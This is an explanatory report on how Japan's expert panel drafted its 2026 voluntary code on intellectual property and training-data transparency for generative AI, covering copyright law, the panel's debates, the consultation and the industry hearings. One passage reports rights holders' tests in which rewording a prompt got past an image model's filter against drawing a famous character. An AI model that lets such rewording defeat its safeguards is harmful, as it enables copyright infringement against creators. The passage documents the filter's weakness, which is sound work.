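# How Japan's expert panel drafted the 2026 intellectual property code for generative AI

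## The panel, the government offices and the law behind the code

Japan's Principles-Code for generative AI (the code) is a non-binding document on intellectual property and transparency. In it, the government asks companies that build or offer generative AI to publish an outline of how they trained their models and to answer some questions about the data they used. An expert panel broadly approved the draft at an online meeting on 18 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*. The government adopted the text on 25 August. No company has to accept the code, so "Urges" in the headline of the agency's report on the adoption, *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, is more accurate than "Require" in the earlier one.

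The Cabinet Office's provisional English version, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, contains three principles. Under Principle 1, a company publishes on its website an outline of its models, its training data and its safeguards for intellectual property. Under Principle 2, a company tells people who are in or preparing for legal proceedings whether its training data includes web addresses they name. Under Principle 3, a company answers a similar question from users who have found existing content that resembles what they generated. A company that does not want to follow a principle may publish its reasons instead. The drafters borrowed this method, known as "comply or explain", from corporate governance.

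The code concerns what outsiders can find out. It does not change what developers may copy. The Copyright Act governs copying, and it gives developers in Japan unusually wide freedom.

### Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act

Japan has a set of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair-use defence of the American kind. The exception that matters most for AI training is Article 30-4. According to the Japan chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, it lets anyone use a work "in any way", as far as necessary, provided that the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, or to let somebody else enjoy them. Reading a novel for its story counts as enjoyment, but using it to adjust a model's parameters ordinarily does not, because nobody is taking in the story.

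The exception covers commercial companies as well as universities. It lets them copy and adapt copyrighted works, and give third parties datasets full of those works. Copyright owners cannot opt out, although they can under the European Union's copyright directive, and the developer need not have had lawful access to the copy. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor on the panel, pointed out in October 2025 that the Act gives owners no claim to compensation for these uses, so developers need neither permission nor payment (Cabinet Office, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）*, 2025, minutes of the panel's eighth meeting).

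A proviso removes the permission where the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests. The kind of work, its purpose and how the developer uses it all affect whether the proviso applies. Its scope is partly unsettled. The Yomiuri Shimbun group has sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei have brought a joint suit. Chambers expects these cases to reduce the uncertainty.

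The purpose test also excludes some training even when the proviso does not apply. Article 30-4 covers only copying for purposes other than enjoyment, so it does not apply if enjoyment is one of several purposes. Suppose a developer takes a finished image model and trains it further on one illustrator's drawings, intending it to reproduce their creative expression. The developer is analysing data, but is also copying the drawings so that people can enjoy that expression, and therefore needs the illustrator's permission or another exception. The rule is awkward to enforce because the same computation on the same files may or may not be covered, depending on the developer's intent, and the illustrator can see neither the files nor the intent.

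The technology this rule covers has also changed. Kiyoshi Shin, a panel member who runs a company that uses AI in games, recalled that in 2023 and 2024 the panel had worried about LoRA, a form of extra training that needs little computing power and can tune a model to a particular artist's style. By the autumn of 2025, Shin told the eighth meeting, image models from Google and ByteDance could keep a character consistent from a single picture, with no extra training. If so, a rule aimed at extra training for imitation covers less of the imitation than it did. The dispute then shifts towards general training, where Article 30-4 is most permissive, and towards the output, which it does not excuse.

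A neighbouring provision, Article 47-5, permits minor uses of a work that accompany the results of a computerised analysis, such as the snippet under a link in a search engine. It may apply where an AI system looks up stored documents while it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Atsushi Okada, a practising lawyer on the panel, gave it the clearest explanation of how a copyright exception bears on a code about disclosure. Okada said that training on pirated copies is not automatically unlawful in Japan, and neither is ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a website tells data-collecting programs which pages to leave alone. Okada argued that it is therefore worth having companies state what they do, and having a false statement count against them. Okada added that even a careful interpretation of the exceptions is of little use to copyright owners who cannot find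 out how a model was trained, because they cannot enforce whatever claims the law leaves them. This is a persuasive argument for disclosure in general, but it does not settle whether voluntary disclosure is enough.

### The AI promotion act and its "spirit"

In May 2025 the Diet passed the AI promotion act (Act No. 53 of 2025), a framework law on the research, development and use of AI. It came fully into force on 1 September 2025. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on Japanese AI law, says that the act has 28 articles and no penalties, and that only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. According to Chambers, the act contains no rules on intellectual property.

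Article 3 of the Act lists copyright infringement among the harms that improper development or use of AI could encourage, and for that reason calls for measures to ensure transparency in its development and use. The Act also provides for a basic plan and for guidelines. Director-General Nakahara, who heads the office that drafted the code, told the eighth meeting that transparency leading to the protection and use of intellectual property was an urgent part of this work, and that the office was considering "something like a guideline" to accompany the Act when it came into operation.

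The link between the Act and the code is nevertheless loose. The purpose clause of the English version describes the code as "drawing upon the spirit" of the Act. The August draft, the Cabinet Office's *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）*, uses the phrase 趣旨を踏まえつつ, roughly "bearing in mind the purpose of". That is weaker than Jiji Press's description of the draft as "based on" the Act. Responding to the first draft in January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, asked which article the code was based on. The final purpose clause still names none, most likely because no article gives the government specific power to issue such a code, and a document without legal force does not need one.

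A more direct ancestor of the code is the government's intellectual property plan of June 2025. As Nakahara summarised it, the plan recorded that rights holders were getting no opportunity to be paid, and that businesses hesitated to use AI tools because the AI companies' reluctance to disclose left them exposed to lawsuits. The plan's remedy was to encourage disclosure through guidelines and to secure transparency as the government put the Act into practice. Its concern for users as well as authors makes Principle 3, which covers questions from users, easier to understand.

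### Which office does what

The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters (IP Strategy Headquarters), headed by the Prime Minister, is the government body for intellectual property policy. It decides the annual plan and, according to a notice from the National Diet Library (2026), also published the code. It is separate from the Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters, which the Prime Minister also heads and which began work in September 2025 under the AI promotion act.

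The Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office is the panel's secretariat. Its officials wrote the drafts, explained them to the panel and handled the panel's administration. Under the code, they also receive filings from companies that accept the code and publish a list of those companies with links. They will not review the filings or answer questions about them from third parties.

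The panel (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, the expert panel on intellectual property rights in the era of AI) is an advisory body. Under its terms of reference, set out in the Cabinet Office's *「AI時代の知的財産権検討会」の開催について* (2023), its meetings are public as a rule and its minutes and papers are to be published, though the chair may withhold them if publicity would hamper frank discussion. Twelve government units attend as observers, including the Fair Trade Commission and the copyright division of the Agency for Cultural Affairs.

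That agency is responsible for copyright, and in 2024 it issued *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which sets out how Article 30-4 applies to training and when AI output infringes. It is interpretive guidance on whether a use is lawful, and the courts make the final decision. The code instead covers what a company tells people about that use. At the eighth meeting, Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor on the panel, said that the guidance gives robots.txt only a very weak role in machine learning, as one piece of evidence that a database might later be sold commercially. Director-General Nakahara said that under the guidance an AI company may itself be liable if its system can be expected to produce infringing output often, so a company without guardrails runs a legal risk.

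Two other ministries, one responsible for communications and the other for industry, jointly issue the AI Guidelines for Business, a broader voluntary document. A footnote in the code on keeping training logs quotes those guidelines. The panel's chair, Toshiya Watanabe, also chairs the expert group on the guidelines, according to a member list from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026), and the secretariat attends that group as an observer.

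### The thirteen members

The official list of 24 October 2025, attached to the terms of reference, has thirteen names.

| Member | Profession and affiliation |
|---|---|
| Toshiya Watanabe (渡部俊也), chair | Vice president, Institute of Science Tokyo |
| Tatsuhiro Ueno (上野達弘) | Law professor, Waseda University |
| Naoaki Okazaki (岡﨑直観) | Professor of computer science, Institute of Science Tokyo |
| Atsushi Okada (岡田淳) | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto |
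| Yosuke Okada (岡田陽介) | Chief executive, ABEJA |
| Koji Okumura (奥邨弘司) | Law professor, Keio University |
| Yohei Sadoshima (佐渡島庸平) | President, Cork |
| Kiyoshi Shin (新清士) | Professor, Digital Hollywood University; head of AI Frog Interactive |
| Toshiko Takenaka (竹中俊子) | Law professor, University of Washington |
| Yoshiyuki Tamura (田村善之) | Law professor, University of Tokyo |
| Taro Nakahara (中原太郎) | Law professor, University of Tokyo |
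| Kensaku Fukui (福井健策) | Lawyer, Kotto Dori Law Office |
| Masaaki Fukuda (福田昌昭) | Engineering and product executive, Preferred Networks |

Seven of the thirteen members are lawyers of some kind. Yosuke Okada, Shin and Fukuda come from AI companies. Sadoshima, whose company Cork is an agency for manga artists and writers, represents creators. Newspaper publishers, broadcasters, record companies and foreign AI developers have the most to gain or lose, but none has a seat, so they had to make their case from outside the panel.

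The panel's minutes are easy to misread because several surnames recur. They distinguish the two Okadas by adding the first character of the given name in brackets. One is the lawyer Atsushi Okada, whose given name, 淳, can also be read Jun. The other is Yosuke Okada, representative director and chief executive of the AI company ABEJA. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, the member list of a separate committee on AI strategy on which both Okadas sit, gives the same position for Yosuke Okada.

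Two panel members share surnames with officials in the secretariat. Masaaki Fukuda, a panel member, is an AI developer, while the other Fukuda is a counsellor (参事官) in the secretariat who presents the drafts. Taro Nakahara, also a member, is a scholar of civil law who works mainly on torts, while Director-General Nakahara (局長) runs the secretariat. All four spoke at the October 2025 meeting, where member Fukuda and Director-General Nakahara debated opt-outs for a while. Both members were absent from the August 2026 meeting, so every Fukuda or Nakahara who speaks in its minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), is an official.

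### The first phase, 2023 to 2024

Under its terms of reference, dated 4 October 2023, the panel was to sort out the legal issues and consider both legal rules and other responses, such as technology and the return of revenue to creators. Its membership was then almost the same as it was later. The Cabinet Office's list from that phase, *「ＡＩ時代の知的財産権検討会」委員一覧*, includes Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo but not yet Taro Nakahara.

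The panel issued its own call for opinions, held hearings, and discussed a draft of its interim report on 22 April 2024. It concluded in the report that no single instrument would be enough and that law, technology and contracts had to cover one another's gaps. Members came to call this the "trinity" approach. The law determines what developers may do without permission. Contracts can provide creators with payment where the law does not entitle them to it, and technology can block infringing output or provide the checks that make such contracts workable.

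Taro Nakahara, who read the report as a newcomer, told the eighth meeting that he sympathised strongly with the approach but found it timid. The panel had listed technical measures and admitted the limits of each, but had written cautiously about backing any of them with legal rules. It had also observed that freedom of contract allows payments to creators. Nakahara thought it would be difficult to bring such contracts about where Article 30-4 already lets the developer use the work without permission. He noted that the report often used the phrase "is expected to" (期待される), and he thought the panel could now make more active proposals. Ueno had a partial answer on contracts, which was that buying clean digital data from a publisher can be far more efficient than buying books and scanning them. That gives developers a reason to pay for well-prepared data, but much less reason to pay an illustrator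 whose pictures are already online in usable form.

After April 2024 the panel did not meet for eighteen months. When it returned, disclosure was the first item on its list of topics.

### Timeline

The dates below come mainly from the minutes of the eighth, tenth (2025), eleventh (2026), twelfth (2026) and thirteenth meetings. The closing date of the consultation comes from Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Draft Principle Code for Generative AI* (2026).

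| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Eighth meeting, the first since the interim report |
| Between 24 October and 12 December 2025 | Ninth meeting, on the possibility of a voluntary guideline |
| 12 December 2025 | Tenth meeting; the secretariat presents a draft code |
| 26 December 2025 | Public consultation opens |
| 26 January 2026 | Public consultation closes |
| 21 April 2026 | Eleventh meeting, with papers from newspapers, an anti-piracy body, software companies and corporate intellectual property departments |
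| 23 April 2026 | Twelfth meeting, with papers from publishers, commercial broadcasters, record companies and the electronics industry, and from the signatories of a joint opinion |
| 18 August 2026 | Thirteenth meeting; the panel approves the direction and leaves the wording to the chair |
| 25 August 2026 | The IP Strategy Headquarters publishes the code |
| Around autumn 2026 | One option that Director-General Nakahara named in August for when the code would begin to apply |

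## From the panel's return in October 2025 to the first draft

Director-General Nakahara opened the eighth meeting, on 24 October 2025, by explaining that the secretariat had called the panel back in response to the AI promotion act and the intellectual property plan of June 2025. The plan had noted that users feared lawsuits and that Japanese companies used generative AI at work less than companies abroad did. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the plan named the AI Guidelines for Business as one means of encouraging disclosure and also called for approaches to other countries.

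Members were more immediately worried about Sora 2, a video model OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, which produced recognisable characters unless their owners objected. Masaaki Fukuda, the panel member from the AI developer Preferred Networks, also attended other ministries' meetings on AI safety and security, hoping to promote understanding of the technology's proper use and prevent excessive restrictions on research. After seeing how foreign companies behaved, he wondered aloud whether showing such consideration had itself held back Japanese technology. Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer, added that OpenAI's GPT-5 would still draw famous Japanese characters for anyone who asked.

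### Three questions, one of which became the code

The secretariat's discussion paper put three questions to the panel:

- How should work proceed on disclosure about generative AI? The secretariat defined this broadly, to include data collection, labelling, payment for protected data, technology against infringement, and screening for pirated copies and false information.
- Which problems stand in the way of paying for the use of data, given that law, technology and contracts have to work together?
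- What future should policy assume for AI and data, in view of recent technology and court rulings?

Only the part of the first question about disclosure and safeguards led to a text. Payment was left out, largely because members could not see how to calculate or deliver it. Naoaki Okazaki, who builds large language models, said that such a model learns from some 30 trillion words and produces a few hundred or a few thousand at a time. The same information often appears in many of its sources, so nobody can tell which one should be paid for. Identifying the source is easier with RAG, since the operator supplies the documents. Yosuke Okada of ABEJA pointed out that bank charges would exceed payments of 100 or 200 yen per visit by a crawler, the program that collects web pages. Yohei Sadoshima, who was absent, had sent a comment proposing that the panel set up a simple payment scheme first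 and improve traceability afterwards. The secretariat started with disclosure instead, and none of the three principles it later drafted mentions payment.

Koji Okumura, a law professor, argued that if disclosure was meant to help rights holders sue, companies would naturally reveal as little as they could. Okumura wanted the panel to think first of users, who need to know what is in a model before they can rely on it. In Okumura's view, the panel's second phase should shift from making AI safe to develop to making it safe to use. Okumura also suggested a "meaningful" Japanese subset of the European disclosure rules, so that companies expanding into Europe later would not have to do the work twice. The draft reflects the focus on users in Principle 3 and the suggestion about European rules in its reference to the EU.

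### Guideline or law: the meeting of 17 November

The panel held its ninth meeting online to discuss a voluntary guideline. The secretariat brought a list of possible disclosure items for it, modelled on the EU's. The Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting lists opinions without naming the speakers.

Much of the discussion concerned large foreign platforms. Members expected them to ignore a guideline, or to appear to accept it and then give reasons for not following each item. They thought Japanese companies would probably comply. One member from industry said this put compliant developers at a disadvantage, because those who respect robots.txt end up with less data than those who do not. Another had heard from developers that the difference was beginning to affect the quality of their models. A third said that if foreign companies complied only on the surface, the member's own company would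 do the same, which suggests that domestic compliance was less certain than most of the panel assumed.

One member questioned the analogy with corporate governance, from which the secretariat had taken "comply or explain". A listed company that neglects a governance code may lose investors' confidence and, in some cases, its listing, but the member could not see what an AI company would lose by neglecting the AI code. Another objection concerned American companies, which can follow Japan's governance code without much trouble because it resembles American standards. No global standard exists for disclosing how a general-purpose model was trained, however, and the United States does not require such disclosure.

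Several members wanted legal rules to accompany the guideline. Under the rules for Article 47-5 of the Copyright Act, search engines must already respect paywalls and robots.txt to benefit from that exception. One member proposed a similar duty for generative AI, which would give website owners a limited right to opt out of training. In October, Okumura had outlined a narrower version, in which the government could use a cabinet order to add compliance with robots.txt to Article 47-5's conditions for data analysis. Okumura reasoned that companies treat that article as a fallback in case Article 30-4 doesn't cover them, so cautious legal departments would start respecting robots.txt. Yoshiyuki Tamura wanted to go further and also deny the Article 30-4 exception to any company that bypassed an effective, standardised signal.

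Okumura's version would not need a vote in the Diet, but it would put little pressure on developers, because one confident of its position under Article 30-4 would not need the fallback. Members raised more basic objections at the November meeting. One opposed any opt-out because Japan had deliberately chosen a wider exception than the EU, in line with its aim of being the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Another noted that robots.txt was designed for search crawlers and that few people think of it as a signal about training.

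The best argument for a voluntary instrument came from a member who thought the debate about enforcement was misplaced. In the EU, this member said, the duty to disclose comes from the AI Act, which regulates businesses and carries heavy fines, rather than from copyright law. Japan's AI promotion act has no comparable penalties, so anyone who wants EU-style enforcement is asking for a different AI law, which the panel had not been asked to design. The panel could, however, show companies how to honour the general duties in Articles 3(4) and 7 of the existing act. The member was right about the panel's powers but did not answer those who doubted that the instrument would work, and conceded as much by leaving consumers to judge companies that did not comply.

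Other members accepted a guideline because companies would have to state their position on it. The public could then see who had responded and who had not, and a poor response would give the government grounds for legislation. One developer opposed any transparency provisions, even in a guideline, fearing they would damage competitiveness and security.

### How members received the first text

Counsellor Fukuda, the secretariat official, presented the first draft on 12 December. By then, a licensing deal between Disney and OpenAI had been widely reported. Sadoshima, who strongly supported the code, saw the deal as a warning that no Japanese entertainment company was big enough to bargain with OpenAI or Google in that way. Okumura thought it showed that licensing succeeds when it lets ordinary users make things without fear of a lawsuit.

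Opinions varied widely on how hard the text would be to comply with. Taro Nakahara, the civil lawyer, thought that it asked for very basic things and that companies of any size could reasonably be included. Yosuke Okada said that an ordinary AI business would find it quite hard to follow as written, and that any part stricter than the EU AI Act would have almost no effect on foreign companies. Member Fukuda imagined a startup of ten people that had to assign two of them to answering requests. Kiyoshi Shin, who runs a startup, was fairly content with the text, citing its allowance for cost and technical difficulty, its exception for open-source software and the conditions it placed on people making requests.

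The panel again discussed whether to legislate, and this time the Cabinet Office's minutes show who held which view. Fukui called the code voluntary in two ways, because a company can decline it, and a company that accepts it can often explain instead of complying. In the EU, Fukui said, more than twenty companies had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models because a law with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover backed it, and Meta still had not signed. Fukui thought some minimum legal duties on robots.txt and transparency were unavoidable. Toshiko Takenaka also feared that only Japanese companies would comply, but opposed legislation even if the code failed. Takenaka argued that European-style penalties might drive away the American companies that Japan needed as partners in robotics and other industrial AI, and that Japan's shrinking market gave it little power to insist.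 Takenaka preferred to be lenient about training and strict about infringing output.

Director-General Nakahara answered that, in a personal view, some action was necessary. The government's consultation on guidelines under the AI promotion act had drawn a very large number of comments about copyright infringement. Compulsory rules would need a new statute regulating the industry, but a code could operate within the existing act. Nakahara also disputed that compliance was a handicap, since openness might win customers. Nakahara believed that companies already following the EU rules would find the Japanese text considerably less demanding.

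The voluntary code prevailed in 2025, although its supporters wanted different things from it. Atsushi Okada valued it partly as a source of facts for possible legislation. Shin hoped it would not lead straight to harsh penalties. Taro Nakahara asked for wording that would leave open the possibility of future legislation, but the secretariat did not add any. Nobody opposed a public consultation. Watanabe, as chair, took charge of the remaining changes, which officials were to explain to members individually.

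### What changed between 12 and 26 December

The secretariat published the revised text, the December draft, two weeks later. Several changes match requests in the minutes closely.

| Point raised on 12 December | December draft |
|---|---|
| Okazaki: the items suit generative AI and fit other AI badly | Applies to generative AI only |
| Atsushi Okada and Okumura: a rights holder could escape the conditions of Principle 2 by posing as a user under Principle 3 | Users must state their purpose and promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings |
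| Atsushi Okada and Tamura: the suggested caps of five items per request and one request a week would mislead people | Caps of a "considerable" number over a "considerable" period, the terms Tamura had proposed |
| Okumura: no technology can reduce infringing output to zero | Safeguards against such output "to the extent possible" |
| Taro Nakahara, Atsushi Okada and Okumura: a company may be asked to help its own opponent in court | A company may set its own policy for such cases; the draft also points to existing court procedures for obtaining evidence |
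| Atsushi Okada and Shin: companies need examples | A separate set of sample disclosures |

The secretariat also narrowed Principle 2. In the first text, someone preparing a lawsuit could ask for the company's opinion and for details of nearly everything in Principle 1 except the model itself. Under the December draft, they could mainly ask whether the data included a web address or similar item that they named. Sekiguchi (2025), in *Japan opens public comment on AI transparency, IP code for generative models*, described these requests to foreign readers as "limited", which would not have fit the text of two weeks earlier.

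### From "AI" to "generative AI"

The first text covered AI in general, and its title, definitions and three principles all used the term "AI". The secretariat later added "generative" (生成) before the term almost everywhere, but one sentence under Principle 1 in the Japanese version still says "AI businesses" without it.

Okazaki was the only member at the tenth meeting to raise this distinction directly. Okazaki said that today's generative models tend to have similar designs, and that their developers compete mainly through training data. Before generative AI became popular, companies competed by inventing new designs, and they might do so again. A duty to publish a model's architecture could then expose a trade secret. Okazaki also mentioned the many systems that generate nothing for the public, such as those for online shopping or financial risk management. A company that supplies them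 may never run a crawler and would not know how to answer a question about robots.txt.

Okazaki asked only that the secretariat hear from AI businesses, and did not propose a new title. Atsushi Okada had suggested more broadly that the code might begin with the kinds of AI and the companies that affect society most, and expand later. The decision came after the meeting, in the revisions left to the chair. The minutes record no reason for it, but Okazaki's comment is the most likely source.

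The change was partly a return to the secretariat's October question, which was already about disclosure concerning generative AI. Principle 3, which deals with things people have generated, could also hardly apply to a credit-scoring system. The change dealt with Okazaki's objection but did not help small companies that do offer generative AI to the public. A definition of "generative AI" appeared only in the August draft.

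### The December draft and its two models

The draft consisted of the following parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To balance progress in generative AI with protection of intellectual property and give rights holders and users a safe environment |
| Companies covered | Developers and service providers that offer generative AI to the public, including foreign companies serving Japan |
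| Method | Comply or explain |
| Acceptance | A public statement, a filing with the secretariat and a yearly review; the secretariat publishes a list |
| Principles 1 to 3 | A published outline, answers to people in or preparing for legal proceedings, and answers to users |
| Exception | A company that cannot disclose something because it builds on open-source software may give details of the software's licence instead |
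| Limits on explaining | Pointing to a restriction in the terms of use is not enough; the company must say why the restriction exists |
| Later steps | Possible government incentives, and revision when needed |

The December draft's purpose clause named two models. The secretariat took much of the content, namely the measures on transparency and copyright, from the EU AI Act, and took the method from Japan's Stewardship Code. That code, first issued in 2014, sets out how institutional investors such as asset managers and pension funds should deal with the companies whose shares they hold. An investor that accepts the code announces this on its website, explains any departure from the code's principles and reviews its statement every year. The Financial Services Agency publishes a list of investors that have accepted it. The draft's acceptance procedure is nearly the same, except that the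 secretariat takes the agency's role.

The choice of model matters for the argument about sanctions at the ninth meeting. Rules for listed companies carry the risk of delisting, but the Stewardship Code does not. Any pressure to follow it comes mainly from clients, who can move their money to another manager. A code for AI companies on this pattern depends on customers caring enough about intellectual property to choose a supplier by its disclosures. The draft expressed hope that the market would reward good practice, but in December 2025 member Fukuda said that a company could not yet tell whether it would.

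The European model was also awkward because Okumura and Fukui had already disagreed about how voluntary the EU's own code of practice was, and because naming the AI Act invited comparison with a law that has penalties. The August draft dropped the reference to the AI Act but kept the one to the Stewardship Code.

Foreign companies reading the draft in translation could also think it is legally binding. The Cabinet Office's provisional English version, *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency for the appropriate use*, has a passage on method that "requires them to comply with the principles" on a comply-or-explain basis. The Japanese verb translated as "requires", 求める, can also mean "ask for", which is the better reading because the document has no legal force.

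### What the secretariat left open

The December draft ended with a page of notes that the first text had lacked. The secretariat listed five matters for further consideration:

- which items companies should disclose under Principle 1, and which people could ask about under Principles 2 and 3;
- how detailed the disclosures should be;
- how to treat Principles 2 and 3;
- what allowance to make for startups, given that the code covers anyone offering generative AI to the public;
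- how to spread the principles among companies, including foreign ones, and what incentives to offer.

This left little of substance settled beyond the voluntary method and the restriction to generative AI. The English translation of the third item, "The status of Principles 2 and 3", is vaguer than the original. The Japanese item is about how to think about handling (扱い) the two principles, which could cover merging them, changing their conditions or removing them.

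The item on incentives was the least specific. At the ninth meeting, a member had suggested extra points in public tenders for companies that followed the guideline, or exclusion from government procurement for those that did not. Member Fukuda asked again in December for recognition in procurement. The draft expressed only a hope for "certain incentives" in government projects and schemes, without naming any project, scheme or ministry that would provide them.

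## The public consultation and the hearings of April 2026

The secretariat took comments on the December draft from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026. It supplied the draft and the sample disclosures in Japanese and English. It received 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. Both figures include repeat submissions from the same sender.

The panel saw the results on 21 April in a 31-slide digest from the Cabinet Office. Ten slides cover the general approach, eleven cover Principle 1, five cover Principle 2, three cover Principle 3 and two cover the exception for open-source software. Counsellor Fukuda told the panel that officials had edited the comments to bring out their point. Each entry is a sentence or a short paragraph, with no name and no indication of how many people held the view. The officials promised to reply to the comments and propose amendments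 after the hearings.

The digest therefore lists arguments without showing which side was larger. The entries include a call for penalties and a call for an ordinary guideline without "comply or explain". One commenter described creators who close their social media accounts or delete their work to keep it out of training data. Another wrote of people who use AI to imitate a particular illustrator and damage that person's reputation, and said there was a limit to how far an individual could fight this by hiring a lawyer. Others worried that foreign companies would avoid Japan and leave its people without the most advanced AI.

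Some organisations published their full comments, which show what the digest omits. The Japan Association of New Economy, which did not speak at the hearings, had suggested connecting the filing procedure to existing government portals for businesses. The digest keeps that suggestion almost word for word. It leaves out two points about the secretariat's own procedure: the association's complaint that the government had not talked to AI companies beforehand about what was feasible, and a request from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an international industry association, for a second consultation on the revised text.

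### Nine presentations in two mornings

The panel heard four groups on 21 April and five on 23 April, in two-hour meetings. Members could check facts after each presentation and ask longer questions at the end. Several members missed all or part of the meetings. Kensaku Fukui and Toshiko Takenaka, who had argued for and against legislation in December, both left the first meeting after the newspapers had spoken. Takenaka and three other members missed the second meeting, and Fukui again stayed for only half an hour. Koji Okumura could listen to the first hour of that meeting but not take part.

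| Group | Position on having a code | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association | For; wants it soon, and stronger | Publishers cannot find out how AI companies use their articles |
| CODA, an anti-piracy body for Japanese content | For, urgently | Content companies are too small to face large AI developers alone |
| BSA | Supports the aim, but wants a plain reference guideline without Principles 2 and 3 | The code would be compulsory in practice and burden lawful training |
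| Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA), for corporate intellectual property departments | For the aim and for soft law; wants a gradual start | Excessive demands would expose trade secrets and produce disclosure in form only |
| Book, magazine and digital publishers | For | The public must be able to see what AI companies use, and new works depend on payment for old ones |
| Commercial broadcasters | For, with amendments | AI answers draw users away from websites that live on advertising |
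| Recording industry | For, with checks on how it works | Rights holders need enough information to enforce their rights |
| JEITA, the electronics and information technology association | Wants the draft reconsidered | Uniform demands burden services that carry little risk of infringement |
| Eleven AI startups, represented by ABEJA | Against most of the draft | Disclosure would cost a lot and do little to protect copyright |

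JIPA and JEITA both have AI companies and rights holders among their members, so neither fits neatly on one side. JIPA usually lets a member company present its opinions, but this time its executive director did so, because people with different interests had written the opinion together. In *生成AIプリンシプル・コード案に対するJIPA意見概要*, Ueno (2026), who is no relation to the panel's Tatsuhiro Ueno as far as the minutes show, asked for disclosure only of items that truly serve transparency. Atsushi Okada asked which items those were, but JIPA had not worked out an answer. Okumura asked whether even the secretariat's sample disclosures would reveal trade secrets, and JIPA replied only that a model's architecture and specifications often would. All four industry groups raised trade secrets, but such a general objection was of little use to the drafters.

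### What the rights holders had run into

The newspapers' association described practices that a code might change. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 21 April, it said that publishers use robots.txt to block AI crawlers, but that some AI companies ignore the file, conceal their crawlers' names or get the articles from another business. Publishers cannot negotiate licences for uses they don't know about, and AI companies have little reason to sign one if they can collect articles without permission.

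Atsushi Okada asked whether the existing legal procedures for obtaining evidence, before and during a lawsuit, were inadequate. If they were, Okada added, there was a more basic doubt about how far companies would cooperate with a voluntary code. Citing its members' experience of suing Perplexity, the association said that gathering and analysing evidence before filing had taken the publishers a great deal of time, money and staff, though it gave no figures. They had also had to decide whom to sue, since many other companies looked suspicious. The association expected the code to make this choice easier.

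That answers about half of Okada's question. If companies publish their crawlers' names and describe their data sources under Principle 1, a newspaper can narrow down which companies it suspects. But a company that already expects a lawsuit has much less reason to answer a direct question under Principle 2.

CODA had been negotiating with OpenAI over Sora 2, the video model that had alarmed the panel in October. Its representative, Goto, compared the talks to a Little League baseball team playing a Major League one, and expected that the bigger side would soon stop turning up. When Tatsuhiro Ueno asked for specifics, Goto described tests on an earlier generative system without naming it. Entering "Doraemon", the name of a cartoon robot cat, did not produce the character, but changing the prompt produced it as often as the testers liked. CODA told the developer that Article 30-4 does not cover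 training that is partly for enjoyment. It also passed on legal advice that the American fair-use defence was unlikely to apply, and repeatedly asked the developer to stop.

According to CODA's written opinion, some foreign companies respond to such complaints by saying that they have taken technical measures and are therefore not responsible, while the infringement continues. The Doraemon tests help to explain this, because a filter that stops one prompt and misses the next lets a company point to a safeguard while the character still appears. However, the tests are evidence about output, and more disclosure of training data would not have stopped the character from appearing. CODA expected disclosure to matter less for famous characters than for little-known works, whose authors struggle to show that a model learned from them.

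The publishers also thought that Japan had few lawsuits because suing is burdensome, not because there were few disputes. They wanted AI companies to train under licence, a subject the secretariat had left out of the draft. Their slides cite a March 2026 report in which Britain's Publishers Association found an established market for AI licences and predicted that the number of publishers in it would nearly double that year. Licences for RAG were growing especially fast, because a publisher can measure that use and charge for it. This is some evidence that payment can work, though it comes from a trade association with an interest in the market.

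Commercial broadcasters said their immediate loss was in website visits, since many users are satisfied with an AI summary and never open the source. They also complained of fake news footage. After an earthquake in the San'in region of western Japan, someone posted an AI-made video of fissures in the Tottori sand dunes, and broadcasters and the prefecture had to issue warnings. The broadcasters asked the panel to amend the draft, start using it and keep looking for ways to make it effective.

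### The case against the draft

No foreign AI developer spoke for itself at either meeting. The BSA came closest, since its January 2026 comment lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its members. It argued that law-abiding companies do not expect the government to ask for more than the law requires, and that the code would undermine the certainty Article 30-4 was meant to give them. At the hearing, it warned that companies would move to places where training is more predictable, and that models would then learn from less Japanese data.

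This warning is only partly convincing, because the December draft covered foreign companies serving Japan wherever they trained their models. A company could decline the code or leave the Japanese market, but it would gain nothing under the code by moving its training to another country. The warning is more convincing as a claim that the draft would hurt Japan's reputation as an easy place to do business, though that effect is harder to measure.

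The eleven startups, among them Stockmark, Soracom and Ridge-i, were more hostile. Their speaker was Furukawa, a lawyer at ABEJA who has helped draft the AI Guidelines for Business. In a paper, Furukawa asked why copyright should get more help with evidence than other rights. At the hearing, Furukawa pointed out that no comparable request exists even where life and health are at stake, and that copyright owners around the world were already suing AI companies without such disclosure. Furukawa suggested that if Japan wanted an international model, it should use the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which already has a section on copyright.

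Furukawa also compared generative AI to a photocopier. A customer who copies a protected picture is to blame for it, and nobody asks the manufacturer to disclose information or install safeguards in case that happens. The comparison works well when a user uploads a picture of a character and asks for more like it, but less well for CODA's tests, where the testers entered a prompt and the character's appearance came from the model. In a related point two days earlier, Yoshiyuki Tamura had said that a single training image may count for very little, but that a model trained on many pictures labelled "Doraemon" depends heavily on them as a group.

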